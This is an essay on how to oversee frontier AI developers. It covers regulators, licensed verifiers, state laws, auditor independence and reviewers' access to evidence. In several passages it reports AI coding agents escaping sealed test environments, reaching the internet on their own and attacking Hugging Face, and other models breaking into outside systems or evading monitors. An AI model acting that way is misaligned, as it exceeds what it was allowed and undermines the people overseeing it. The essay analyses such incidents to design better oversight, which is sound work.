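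American banking provides a more direct test. The law makes federal and state supervisors take turns examining many state-chartered banks, so economists can compare how the two treat the same bank. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2014) found that federal supervisors downgraded banks almost twice as often as state supervisors did, and linked the states' leniency to more bank failures. The leniency was related to concern for the local economy and, to some extent, to differences in resources. The paper found no support for the theory that state supervisors were lenient because they hoped for jobs in the industry.

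California's attorney general sued OpenAI even though the state has a strong financial reason to avoid confronting AI developers. California attracted $366 billion in AI-related venture capital in 2026, half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic, and the Los Angeles Times reports that the money helped turn the state's budget deficit into a surplus. One lawsuit does not disprove regulatory capture, particularly when an elected official brings it after a widely publicised attack. A harder test is whether officials remain as strict in a year without such an attack.

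Banning regulators' staff from moving straight to jobs at developers may still be sensible, but the banking study suggests that this would leave much of the problem unsolved. A second regulator with different local interests would probably help more. The Commission could be that second regulator for American developers, since it has less to lose if one of them slows down.

### Technical staff

The lack of technical staff and access is a more immediate weakness. By May 2026, three months before its enforcement powers began, the Commission had held four or five meetings with Anthropic about its Mythos model without getting access to it. OpenAI had offered access to one of its models, but officials had not decided who would use it. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* argued that European regulators depend on companies' voluntary cooperation.

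Article 92 solves part of this problem because, since August, a developer that refuses access for an evaluation can face a fine. It does not provide staff who can use that access. Prabhakar and colleagues note that the Act depends on adequate institutional capacity, and that agencies need staff who can test a system and monitor it afterwards. Their study compares written policies, so it cannot show whether the AI Office has enough such staff.

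The Commission is building its own secure test environments so it does not have to rely on developers' claims, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). It can also draw on the 60-member scientific panel. Both are useful, but experts who advise part-time cannot follow a company's training runs from week to week. A levy on developers could pay for permanent staff, and a power like section 166 could be used to bring in specialists for unusual problems at the developer's expense.

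A regulator that hires outside specialists still needs expertise of its own. An outside expert can work out how an agent escaped, but someone at the regulator has to know enough to ask which other runs had the same weakness, and to notice if the answer leaves some out.

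## Licensed private verifiers

A regulator that lacks technical staff could license private organisations to check AI systems on its behalf. An independent verification organisation (IVO) is a private body that a government has licensed or designated to check AI systems or developers against set criteria. Several American states wrote IVOs or similar bodies into law in 2026.

Britain's annual car test works in a similar way. The government decides how worn a tyre may be and authorises private garages to check. A garage that passes unsafe cars can lose its authorisation. A separate rule requires drivers to have their cars tested. Without it, garages would mostly test the cars of careful drivers.

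### From public standard to lost licence

An AI version would start with a public standard, such as a requirement that staff notice within an hour if a coding agent escapes its test environment. Before licensing a verifier, a government agency would examine its staff, methods and ties to the industry. The verifier would test the agent, read the developer's records and issue a finding. If the verifier's work proved unreliable, the agency would revoke its licence.

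The public standard is the weakest part of the laws so far. Under the Connecticut General Assembly's *Public Act No. 26-100* (2026), each applicant proposes its own definition of acceptable risk, along with the metrics and target levels. The state can turn the applicant down but does not have to write a standard itself. Gillian Hadfield, an AI governance professor quoted by Fathom, an organisation that campaigns for IVOs, describes the law differently, saying that the government sets the safety outcomes and licensed experts verify them.

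California moved in the same direction. An earlier version of its bill would have created a commission to publish minimum and advanced standards, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. Under the final text, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), would-be verifiers instead propose the benchmarks and methods they would use, and a state agency must consider existing standards when it decides who qualifies.

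There is a decent reason to let verifiers propose their own standards. As Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy (2026) point out in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, there is no settled science of frontier assessment, and verifiers with different methods might discover better ones. But they might also compete for customers by offering an easy test, so the agency needs people who can recognise a lenient proposal. Licensing therefore reduces the government's need for expertise by less than it first appears to.

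Revoking licences is also difficult in practice. California's agency must have procedures for suspending verifiers over conflicts of interest, misrepresentation, poor records or cybersecurity lapses. Connecticut can also revoke approval if a verified model causes harm the verifier was supposed to guard against and that harm reflects a serious flaw in the verifier's methods. This test is sensible but could easily miss careless verifiers, because serious harm is rare. If a verifier had approved five models, each with a 1% chance of causing such harm in a given year, it would have about an 84% chance of completing Connecticut's three-and-a-half-year pilot without an incident.

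A faster check would be to give verifiers a system with known flaws and see how many they find. In *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) suggest a similar check for individual evaluators, who would take proficiency tests like those used in forensic laboratories.

### Who has to be verified

Licensing determines who may do the checking, but the states differ on whether a developer must submit to being checked.

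California's SB 813 explicitly does not require developers to hire an IVO, and the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, who wrote the law, calls the framework voluntary. A companion law, described in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), regulates the auditors who check compliance with state law. Illinois, by contrast, requires audits but does not license the auditors under its General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. It was the third state to impose safety and reporting duties on large AI developers, after California and New York, and it went further than either by requiring an annual independent audit, according to Levi, Ridgway and colleagues in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026).

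| Law | Who must act | From when | What is checked | Who designates verifiers | What happens on failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 813 | The Government Operations Agency; developers may volunteer | Agency's rules due by 1 January 2028 | Risks of an AI system or model | The agency | A verifier can lose its designation; the law sets no penalty for developers |
| California AB 1405 | Anyone selling or conducting audits of AI compliance with state law | 1 January 2029 | Controls, processes or systems needed for that compliance | Auditors register with the same agency, which need not test their competence first | Removal from the register and referral to the attorney general |
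| Illinois SB 315 | Developers of frontier models with annual revenue above $500 million | 1 January 2028, or 90 days after qualifying if later | Compliance with the law's framework and disclosure rules, including internal controls | Nobody; the developer hires a competent auditor | Up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one |
| Connecticut HB 5222 | The Department of Consumer Protection; developers may volunteer | 1 October 2027 until 31 March 2031 | AI models, against risk levels the verifier proposes | The department, which can approve up to five | A developer can lose its verification and a verifier its approval |

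California's statute sets a 2028 deadline for the agency's application rules and criteria, so the first verifiers could be designated later. Kalkar and colleagues incorrectly give 2028 as the deadline for designating verifiers.

None of the three states both licenses verifiers and requires developers to use a licensed one. An Illinois developer could choose a verifier that California had designated, which would probably help show that its auditor was competent, but it could also choose a firm that no government had examined.

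The second gap in the Illinois audit is that it mostly tests developers against their own rules. Each company must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, and the auditor reports whether the company has followed it. The law does require the framework to cover internal use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. But a company whose framework requires monitors only on tests with internet access could pass its audit even if agents in its other tests found their own way online, as OpenAI's agents did.

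The fines are small too. The maximum for a first violation is about 0.2% of annual revenue for a company just above the revenue threshold, and a much smaller share for the leading developers, which earn far more. Publication may matter more to them, since they must post a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it.

Making audits compulsory may limit what they achieve. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, told Jefferson Public Radio that organisations tend to do the minimum when an assessment exists only to meet a legal requirement. He thinks this can make it harder for assessors to win support for deeper changes. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a California legislator, worries more about companies that test their models for show, and thinks strong legal requirements can prevent that (Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed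 to keep AI from killing us all*).

Both problems are plausible, but a worse problem with a voluntary scheme is that the developer most likely to refuse verification is the one with something to hide. Customers might eventually avoid such a developer, but the people most at risk may not be its customers. Hugging Face, for example, was attacked because of what OpenAI's agents were doing in a test, and no buyer of ChatGPT would have noticed a missing certificate for that test.

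California may go further. Governor Gavin Newsom asked a group of experts to report in November 2026 on whether the state should require embedded evaluators at companies developing the most powerful systems, and whether it should define an adequate AI audit. The second question also matters outside California, because Illinois tells auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards" and best practices, which leaves them a lot of discretion in a field this new.

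Two other states are at earlier stages. Virginia has commissioned a study of whether IVOs would be useful, and an Ohio bill introduced in December 2025 would create a voluntary licence.

### The federal proposals

The FRONTIER AI Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in Congress in July 2026, would add a requirement that the state laws lack. Very large frontier developers would have to undergo an assessment every six months by IVOs licensed through the Department of Commerce. Representative Ted Lieu, a co-chair of the House AI caucus, called in September for a committee vote. Congress had not passed the bill by the start of December.

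The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act has made less progress. It appeared as a discussion draft in June and was still one in October, according to Kalkar and colleagues. It also calls for twice-yearly assessments by verifiers that CAISI would license. The draft would override some state AI laws, so it could replace state schemes before anyone had learned much from them. Illinois allows a more limited substitution, in which a developer can comply by meeting a federal standard if the state judges that standard equivalent to its own, including on audits.

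Google's proposal would put the industry in charge of more of the work. On 14 July, Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, called for a standards body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private organisation that oversees American brokers and answers to a government regulator. Developers would submit models up to 30 days before release for tests of dangerous cyber, biological and deceptive capabilities. Participation would be voluntary at first, but later required to deploy a model in the United States. According to Nguyen and colleagues, Bloomberg reported three days later that the White House was reviewing a proposal based on the same template.

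The White House's most visible step since then, the September accord, has each company hire its own auditor instead of having a shared body examine them all. If Google's plan covered only models awaiting release, it would also have missed the July attack. Nguyen and colleagues want any such body to have access to undeployed internal systems, which would close that gap.

Kalkar and colleagues object that legislators are building IVOs almost entirely around frontier models and catastrophic risks. They would extend verification to the hospitals, employers and other organisations that use AI. Some of the group work for evaluation organisations, which might gain from a larger market, but they make a good point about thresholds. They cite a draft bill from Anthropic under which the government would act only on an imminent risk of at least 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. The break-in at Hugging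 Face, which exposed limited private data, fell far below that threshold. With so few qualified verifiers, it makes sense to start with the most dangerous systems, but that is no reason to ignore those systems' smaller failures.

### Legal protection for verified firms

A voluntary scheme has to give developers a reason to join, usually some protection in lawsuits. An early version of California's bill, recorded in the history on CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), would have given a certified developer a "rebuttable presumption" of reasonable care. If someone sued over an injury, the court would have assumed that the developer had been careful unless the injured person showed otherwise.

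The final law is much weaker. An audit's adherence to a recognised standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm from AI. The audit could even help the injured person by showing that the developer knew about a flaw and left it alone.

Connecticut chose a middle option, letting a verified developer use its verification as evidence if a private party sues over injury or property damage, but only for the specific risks the verifier checked. The developer cannot use that evidence against the attorney general or a state agency. A developer that acted recklessly, misled its verifier or failed to make a required correction loses the benefit.

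The argument for legal protection is that it encourages companies to volunteer, and that a company with a verifier on the premises is safer than one without. The argument against it is that verifiers will sometimes miss things, and the people harmed will then find it harder to get compensation.

Suppose a developer has a 1% chance each year of causing $1 billion in damage, and courts would make it pay in full. Its expected bill is $10 million a year, so it buys an $8 million safeguard that removes the risk. Now suppose a state offers verified developers legal protection that would halve that bill, and verification costs $1 million. The developer can get verified, skip the safeguard and expect to pay $6 million in total. It saves $2 million, while the expected damage to everyone else rises from zero to $10 million. Only a verifier that insists on the safeguard would prevent this.

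Courts may rarely make developers pay in full. In that case, protection from lawsuits would remove little incentive to be careful, but it would also be worth little to developers. If the developer expected to pay only a tenth of the damage, its bill would be $1 million, and it would not spend another $1 million to halve it. Protection attracts the most volunteers when lawsuits already give developers a good reason to be careful.

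The case for protecting verified developers from lawsuits therefore has to rest on what verifiers add beyond the fear of being sued. They may well add something, because a company cannot fix a flaw it has not found, and CAISI's testers found flaws in ChatGPT Agent that OpenAI had missed. But a state can get the same benefit by requiring verification, as Illinois does with audits, and then it does not need to limit other people's right to compensation to attract volunteers. Government purchasing rules or cheaper insurance could also reward verified developers.

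If a state offers protection, Connecticut's version is much safer than a general presumption, though it may be too modest to attract anyone. The state must evaluate the pilot by the end of 2028, 15 months after it begins. That should be enough time to count the volunteers, but not to see whether they cause less harm.

The Great American draft would make the verifiers themselves immune from lawsuits except for wilful misconduct. Some protection is reasonable, since few firms would risk assessing a frontier model if one mistake could bankrupt them. But if a law combined this immunity with a strong presumption in favour of developers, someone injured through a flaw that the verifier carelessly missed might have nobody to sue.

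### What a finding covers

Even a competent verifier can vouch only for what it examined. Kalkar and colleagues argue that a finding should apply to a defined system or service, not to a developer, a family of models or a brand. They say the record should list the system's version, components, permitted uses, operating environment and safeguards, along with anything the verifier left out. In their example, an employer uses one model both to draft emails and to screen job applicants, and only the screening may need an IVO.

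If a verifier gives version 4.1 of the coding agent 300 tasks in a sealed test environment, with a monitor running, and sees no escapes, the result is encouraging but limited, even taken at face value. An agent that escapes in 1% of tasks would still have about a 5% chance of completing all 300 without escaping. If it handled 10,000 tasks a day, it would escape about 100 times daily.

A month later, the developer connects the agent to a service for installing software packages. The model has not changed, and the company could truthfully announce that version 4.1 had passed an independent review. But the verifier tested the agent without this service, and OpenAI's agents got online through a similar one. The verifier needs to repeat the escape tests with the service connected.

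Then a hospital starts using the agent to maintain its patient records system. An error that would take a developer an afternoon to fix could now lock nurses out of the records, and perhaps nobody at the hospital reads alerts overnight. The earlier finding doesn't cover these risks. To assess them, the verifier would need evidence from the hospital as well as the developer.

Frontier systems change constantly, so a finding this narrow might be out of date by the time anyone reads it. Nguyen and colleagues would rather certify a developer's processes and continuous monitoring than one version of a model. The annual audit in Illinois is closer to their approach. It remains relevant after a model update much better than a test result does, but it provides much less evidence about whether any particular agent is safe.

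A developer probably needs both an annual audit and narrower findings. The audit could check how the company decides which systems to monitor and retest, while the findings could cover its riskiest systems and expire after certain changes. Connecticut already requires its verifiers to have procedures for reassessing a model after a material change to its training data, deployment context or intended use. The list does not mention new tools, but it is not exhaustive.

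It would be better to decide before the first test which changes will require another, since a developer in a hurry will be tempted to call any change minor. For the coding agent, these could be a new model version, new credentials, any new connection to an outside network, and the removal of a monitor. The developer would have to tell the verifier before making any of these changes, and could not call the changed agent verified until the verifier had retested it.

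## Who appoints, pays and dismisses the reviewers

A verifier that insists on retesting a changed coding agent delays its customer's release, and the customer can hire someone else next time. California's law requires verifiers to show that they are independent, but a reviewer can be independent in some ways and not in others.

| Part of independence | What would weaken it at an AI developer |
|---|---|
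| Selection | The developer chooses its own evaluator |
| Pay | The developer sets the fee or can withhold it |
| Other business | The evaluator also earns money from the developer's products |
| Tenure | The evaluator needs the developer to renew a short contract |
| Removal | The developer can end the contract early |
| Future employment | The evaluator's staff hope to work for the developer |
| Shared outlook | The evaluator's staff think like the developer's staff and miss the same problems |

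### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on selection and pay comes from Gujarat. In 1996 the state's High Court ordered plants with high pollution potential to submit yearly audits by private firms, which the plants hired and paid themselves. The state regulator certified the auditors, could decertify any who filed false reports, and did not let a firm audit the same plant for more than three years in a row.

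Plants could still shop around for a lenient auditor. They paid about $480 for an audit on average, but the work should have cost about $800 for a typical textile plant, so some auditors probably never took all the measurements.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different system over two years. Their sample was 473 plants, mostly textile factories, in two industrial regions. They left 240 plants in the old system and randomly put 233 into a new one, which differed in four ways:

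1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
2. The auditor got a flat fee of about $900 from a central pool, enough to cover the work and a modest profit.
3. Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without announcing their visits.
4. In the second year, the fee depended on accuracy. The half of auditors whose readings came closest to these "back-checks" got about $1,050 per audit, and the least accurate quarter got about $700.

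Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulate air pollution, but the back-checks found that 59% did. Most of the auditors' readings fell just under the limit, where they would attract little attention. Across all pollutants, 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed that a plant was within the limit.

The new system made such false readings 80% less likely. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported more honestly on the plants in the new one, so the improvement did not depend on attracting more honest firms.

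Pollution also fell, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, about a fifth of the usual spread between readings. This result is less certain than the one on honesty, because a few extremely dirty plants in the old system increased the difference. When Duflo and colleagues capped the most extreme readings, the reduction shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

The dirtiest plants made most of the cuts in pollution, and the share of readings within the limits barely changed. That makes sense, because the regulator saved its harshest penalties for the worst polluters. It had disconnected the utilities of about a tenth of these plants in the year before the experiment. With a weaker regulator, honest reports might have reduced pollution much less.

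Every plant in the new system got random assignment, central payment, a higher fee and back-checks as a package, so the experiment cannot show that central payment alone makes auditors honest. Duflo and colleagues had too few plants to test each change separately, and they doubted that some of them would work alone. If a central pool paid the auditors but plants still chose them, lenient auditors would still get more work. If the researchers had assigned auditors at random but kept the old fee, many auditors could not have afforded to take the measurements.

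The accuracy bonus began a year after the other changes, so its effect is a little easier to separate from theirs. Reported pollution in the new system had been falling, but it rose by about 0.26 standard deviations, relative to the old system, as soon as the bonus began. The bonus probably made auditors more accurate, although something else could have changed at the same time.

Back-checks would be the hardest part to copy in AI. Two teams that measure the same chimney ten days apart can expect similar numbers, but a developer may replace its model in that time, and two competent evaluators can disagree about what counts as dangerous behaviour. The developer could keep a frozen copy of each model it puts through review, so that a second team could repeat a random sample of the tests. Random assignment would also be more limited, because the experiment used 42 audit firms in its first year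 and far fewer organisations can assess a frontier model.

### Rating agencies and AI verifiers

Before the 2008 financial crisis, American banks bundled home loans into securities and paid credit rating agencies to judge how safe the securities were. The government had designated these agencies, and investors relied on their top grade, AAA. If one agency refused to award it, a bank could try another. The federal Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission reported that Moody's, one of the largest agencies, eventually downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities it had rated AAA in 2006.

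Bad forecasting explains part of this, since an honest agency could also have underestimated the chance of a nationwide fall in house prices. But Duflo and colleagues cite two studies that suggest incentives mattered too. In one, an agency's internal surveillance team judged securities more accurately than the team closer to its customers. The other compared an issuer-paid agency with an investor-paid one. Their ratings of the same companies differed more when the issuer-paid agency had more business at stake.

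A developer that chooses its own reviewer can get a flawed system approved even if every reviewer is honest. Suppose a coding agent has a dangerous flaw, and each of three reviewers would independently have an 80% chance of finding it. If a public agency assigns one of them, the agent has a 20% chance of passing. If the developer can try all three and publish only a favourable report, the chance rises to 49%. A public register of every review that a developer starts would expose this practice, but it would not stop a developer from going straight to the most lenient reviewer.

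In *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, the policy analyst Keller Scholl predicts that licensed AI verifiers would repeat the agencies' mistakes. A verifier that took longer or demanded more than its competitors would lose customers immediately, while any penalty for leniency would come years later and might be small. Scholl notes that the accountants for FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed in 2022, faced a fine of just $745,000.

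Scholl also expects customers to demand strict oversight less than they do in other markets. People buying a building usually want it to meet a strict fire code, but those buying an AI system may prefer light oversight because much of the risk falls on others.

An article in Fortune (2026) draws a more hopeful lesson from finance, arguing that private verification could become an expected sign of credibility, as financial audits did, and that insurance markets could develop around it. Insurers would have some incentive to avoid lenient verifiers, because trusting them would lose the insurers money. But the bond insurers Ambac and MBIA had money at stake in mortgage securities before 2008 and still lost billions of dollars on them.

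Andrew Freedman of Fathom, whose proposal Scholl was criticising, argued that verifiers could keep technical facts separate from political decisions. Even if he is right, that separation doesn't solve the problem of shopping, because a verifier that needs customers can distort the facts without any politician's involvement.

A better answer is to stop developers from choosing their verifiers. Scholl considers random assignment but objects that it would remove the competition that is supposed to make verifiers improve. But assigned verifiers can still compete on accuracy. Auditors in Gujarat's new system could not win work by pleasing a plant, but they could earn more by being accurate. A public agency could similarly give more assignments to the AI verifiers whose findings held up when a second team checked them. Scholl's argument is convincing against arrangements like the Illinois audit,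 where the developer chooses its auditor, but much weaker against a system of assigned verifiers.

Such a system may be hard to enact. In 2010 the US Senate voted for a board that would assign rating agencies to certain securities. Congress instead asked the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the main financial regulator, to study the idea first, and the SEC never adopted it.

### Accenture's other business with Anthropic

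On 18 September 2026 Anthropic named the consulting company Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, leads the work. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), the work includes alignment assessments, tests of safeguards and red-teaming (deliberately trying to make a model misbehave). Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this area over five years.

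Anthropic funds Accenture's work directly. It said that in the long term the money should come from pooled or government sources, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*.

Those sources would not address the two companies' other business with each other. Anthropic (2025) announced in December that it and Accenture were forming a joint business group and that about 30,000 Accenture staff would receive training on Claude, Anthropic's AI model. PYMNTS's *Anthropic and Accenture Team to Help Businesses Deploy AI* cites a Wall Street Journal report that the deal made Accenture one of Anthropic's three largest enterprise customers. Accenture also has the largest deployment of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, according to *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026).

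Some of this may protect the evaluators. Anthropic would probably hesitate to dismiss a firm that is also one of its best customers. Accenture also doesn't need the evaluation fees much. Even if it received all of Anthropic's $1 billion, that would be about $200 million a year, compared with annual revenue of roughly $70 billion. A small evaluator that got most of its income from one developer would be far more dependent.

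But Accenture also makes money by helping other companies adopt Claude. If its evaluators found that Claude agents often escaped their restrictions, its consultants would have to explain this to clients who had bought Claude on their advice.

Suppose instead that a public fund had assigned Accenture to Anthropic at random and paid it a flat fee. That would remove the objections to the selection and the pay, but Accenture's consultants would still lose business if its evaluators published unfavorable findings about Anthropic. To avoid this conflict, the fund would have to assign Accenture to a developer whose products Accenture does not sell. This might be possible because the partnership is not exclusive. Accenture plans to evaluate other developers and Anthropic plans to use other evaluators, according to ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator”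 partnership*.

On the day of the announcement, more than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, published a letter on what would make embedded evaluators meaningfully independent. They said that evaluators should have no other significant commercial business with frontier developers, a condition Accenture appears not to meet. They also said that developers should not own or govern evaluators, and that payment should not depend on the findings. These were minimum conditions, and a developer could meet them all while choosing the most lenient evaluator available and paying it a flat fee.

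### METR and support in kind

METR avoids most of these commercial ties. It relies on donations and says it takes no funding from AI companies or their executives. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, METR assessed Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 model under an unpaid agreement. The Tribune's *Anthropic partners with Accenture on embedded evaluation* reported that METR is also discussing an embedded evaluation pilot with Anthropic, for which METR would use its own resources.

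Anthropic still decides whether to give METR access. An evaluator whose reputation depends on testing the newest models has a reason not to annoy their developers, even if it never charges them. In the past, developers have also given METR free model access and computing credits, which are a kind of payment.

Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, usefully judge this kind of support by whether the provider can withdraw it at will. They treat a philanthropic grant as under the evaluator's control while it lasts, but a provider's credits as only partly under its control. In the twelve African AI evaluation projects they examined, evaluators who designed their own tests but did not control resources such as computing power and model access never had more than partial independence. The sample is small and they worked from documents, but METR would face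 the same problem if a developer cut off its access before an important test.

Donations have their own limits. They run out, and donors decide which risks deserve the next grant.

David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, has questioned METR's independence for another reason, its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. How much this matters is unclear, because a shared outlook can make an evaluator lenient or strict. People who worry about catastrophic risks may trust a developer that claims to share their worries, but they may also look harder for those risks than anyone else would. The greater danger is probably that METR and Anthropic would neglect the same subjects.

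METR's work could partly test Sacks's criticism. It investigated the Hugging Face attack by OpenAI's agents, and it is now investigating cases in which Anthropic's models got into other organisations' systems. If METR is noticeably gentler with Anthropic about similar facts, the criticism will look much stronger. A group without those ties could also read a sample of the same records and see whether it would have asked different questions.

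Embedded evaluators may be more likely to adopt the developer's outlook. Duflo and colleagues discuss psychological research suggesting that auditors cannot stay impartial once they are deeply involved in a client's interests. The Gujarat results suggest that better incentives can overcome much of this bias. But those auditors spent about three days a year at each plant, while embedded evaluators may have lunch with the developer's staff every day. Rotating evaluators between companies would help, though each new evaluator would need time to learn the company's systems.

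### A pooled fund

Kalkar and colleagues propose a fund that would collect money from developers and pay verifiers without letting either side choose the other. A law would require developers to pay fees in advance, based on the workload and complexity of their evaluations. One body would decide which verifiers are qualified. A separately governed fund administrator would pay verifiers and assign them to developers. Neither developers nor verifiers would have a role in governing the administrator.

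Verifiers would compete for each job by submitting an evaluation plan. A committee whose members serve fixed terms would judge competence and security first, and compare prices only among the plans that were good enough. A developer could object to its verifier over a documented conflict of interest or a missing qualification, but could not pick the replacement.

The fund would pay the verifier in stages for carrying out the approved plan, whatever the verifier found. It would not pay extra for finding more failures, which should discourage verifiers from exaggerating small ones. Gujarat, by contrast, paid auditors a bonus for accuracy, whether or not the plant was within the limits. The fund could add an accuracy bonus if it had a reliable way to check the findings.

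Kalkar and colleagues propose a reserve to pay for repeating evaluations and investigating incidents, and neither the developers nor the original verifier could block this work. If the reserve paid to repeat a random 20% of evaluations, a verifier that did eight careless ones in a year would have an 83% chance of having at least one of them repeated, though the second team would still have to notice what the first had missed.

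A similar plan in Tech Policy Press would let charities add money to the fund. A voluntary fund would be less secure, because companies could stop contributing. Even the trust that Meta set up for its Oversight Board, which reviews the company's content decisions, relies on Meta to keep adding money.

Pooling also works best with many contributors, but a handful of frontier developers would supply most of this fund's money. They could lobby together for lower fees or faster reviews. Kalkar and colleagues point out that American drug companies have paid fees towards the government's review of their products since 1992. That precedent is mixed. A company cannot choose who reviews its drug, but Congress has to renew the fees every five years, and the Food and Drug Administration first negotiates performance goals with the industry, including how quickly it reviews new drugs. A permanent fee,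 with no role for developers in setting deadlines, would be safer for AI.

### Future employers

The US Patent and Trademark Office resembles a pooled fund in some ways. Patent applicants pay fees to the office, which assigns each application to a salaried examiner. But in 2018 the economists Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann found that examiners granted more patents to the companies that later hired them. The examiners were also more lenient with other companies they might plausibly have joined.

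The study of American bank supervisors found no support for this theory, so hopes of a future job do not corrupt every reviewer. Such hopes are probably a greater risk in AI than in banking supervision, because someone who can find a flaw in a developer's monitoring could often help build a better version, and frontier developers can pay far more than governments or nonprofits.

A ban on reviewers working for a developer within a year of reviewing it would reduce the temptation to go easy on it in the hope of a job. The ban would also put off some good candidates, so the fund might have to pay reviewers for that year. Reviewers should also disclose any job talks with a developer's competitors, because someone who hopes to join OpenAI might be unfairly harsh about Anthropic.

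### Terms and dismissals

Reviewers who need someone to reappoint them have a reason to please that person. Defendants neither choose nor pay Washington State's elected judges, but the judges need voters to re-elect them. In 2013 Carlos Berdejó and Noam Yuchtman found that these judges gave sentences about 10% longer for serious crimes at the end of their terms than at the beginning, apparently to please voters. An embedded evaluator with a one-year contract would have a similar reason to please the developer just before renewal. A longer, non-renewable term would remove that reason.

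A longer term does not help much if the developer can end it at any time. On 26 March 2019 Google announced an unpaid council of eight outsiders to advise it on the ethics of AI. One member soon withdrew. More than 2,000 employees signed a petition against another, Kay Coles James, president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, because of her views on transgender people and immigration. Google cancelled the council on 4 April, before it had met.

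The council had not yet criticized Google when the company dropped it, so the decision was not retaliation. But a company with the power to drop its reviewers over an unpopular appointment can also use that power after an unpopular finding.

The Cyber Safety Review Board was much better protected from the companies it examined. The US Department of Homeland Security set it up in 2022 to investigate major cyber incidents, with members from government and industry. In 2024 it reported that Chinese hackers' intrusion into Microsoft's email service was preventable and that Microsoft's security culture was inadequate. Microsoft could not dismiss the members over these findings because it had not appointed them.

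The department could dismiss them, however. On 20 January 2025, the day President Trump took office, it dismissed the members of all its advisory committees, including the board. The board was then investigating Salt Typhoon, a group of Chinese hackers who had broken into American telephone companies. The dismissals stopped the investigation, but because they covered every committee, they are not good evidence that anyone wanted to stop it.

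The department had earlier asked Congress to establish the board in law, which would have made it harder to dismiss all its members with a memo. A law on AI reviewers could also require them to give Congress their evidence and draft findings if they were dismissed, so that a dismissal could not suppress their work.

Secure funding does not prevent dismissals either. One of Kalkar and colleagues' models for the pooled fund is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects American auditors and is funded by mandatory fees. In 2010 the Supreme Court struck down a rule that the SEC could remove board members only for good cause, and in 2021 the SEC removed the board's chairman. The people running an AI fund could be dismissed just as easily.

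Congress could instead place the reviewers in the legislative branch. Only Congress can remove the Comptroller General, who runs its audit office and serves a single 15-year term. But the Supreme Court ruled in 1986 that an official whom Congress can remove may not execute the laws. An AI reviewer with the same protection from removal could publish findings about a developer but could not order the developer to switch off a system.

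## What reviewers may see and publish

Even a reviewer whom the developer cannot dismiss depends on the developer for evidence, because the models, logs and staff are inside the company. The developer may also want to remove parts of the report before publication. In 2026 outside evaluators had to negotiate access and redaction with each company separately, and they got very different terms.

### Five levels of access

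Anyone with an account can test whether a coding agent already on sale will carry out a customer's harmful request. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists tests that METR ran on released models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen with no company involvement. But a tester with only customer access cannot examine a model before its release. If the agent refuses a request, the tester may also be unable to tell whether the model refused or a separate filter blocked it.

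To learn what a model could do if its safeguards failed, a reviewer needs special access, such as access to an early version or one with fewer restrictions. OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing* reports that the company has supported outside tests on early versions of its models since GPT-4. Before OpenAI released GPT-5, outside groups tested the model's ability to work alone on long tasks, deceive people, plan laboratory work and hack. These tests measure capability, so they cannot show what agents have already done inside the company.

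Documents let a reviewer check whether the developer's evidence supports its claims. In a February 2026 report, Anthropic argued that its Claude Opus 4.6 model posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR reviewed the argument and found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a "no". METR thought the report failed to establish Anthropic's conclusion, but accepted the conclusion mainly because of later evidence, including METR's own tests. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* explains that METR had seen the survey questions and some results of internal monitoring. A reader of the public report would probably have missed the counting error.

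The developer writes those documents, however, and may leave out something it never noticed. A reviewer can look for it in training and monitoring records, and can use them to work out what training rewarded, whether agents tried to get around restrictions, and whether the monitors caught them. A reviewer can also test the monitors directly. According to METR, one of its staff members spent three weeks in early 2026 attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities.

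Talking freely with staff helps a reviewer find out what else to ask for. An engineer might mention that her team switched off a monitor because it slowed their jobs. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* that employees help outsiders find their blind spots. Staff can also explain what happened after a warning. This mattered at OpenAI, where people noticed agents misbehaving weeks before the Hugging Face attack.

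Each kind of access is less useful without the others. The reviewer can't verify the engineer's remark without checking when the monitor was running, and months of logs are hard to interpret without help from someone who knows how the company produced them.

### Six days inside OpenAI

Wijk and colleagues had several of these kinds of access when they investigated the Hugging Face attack for METR and Redwood Research, but they had very little time. OpenAI invited them for two days at the end of July and twice more in August, for a total of six days. They spoke with nine OpenAI researchers in some depth.

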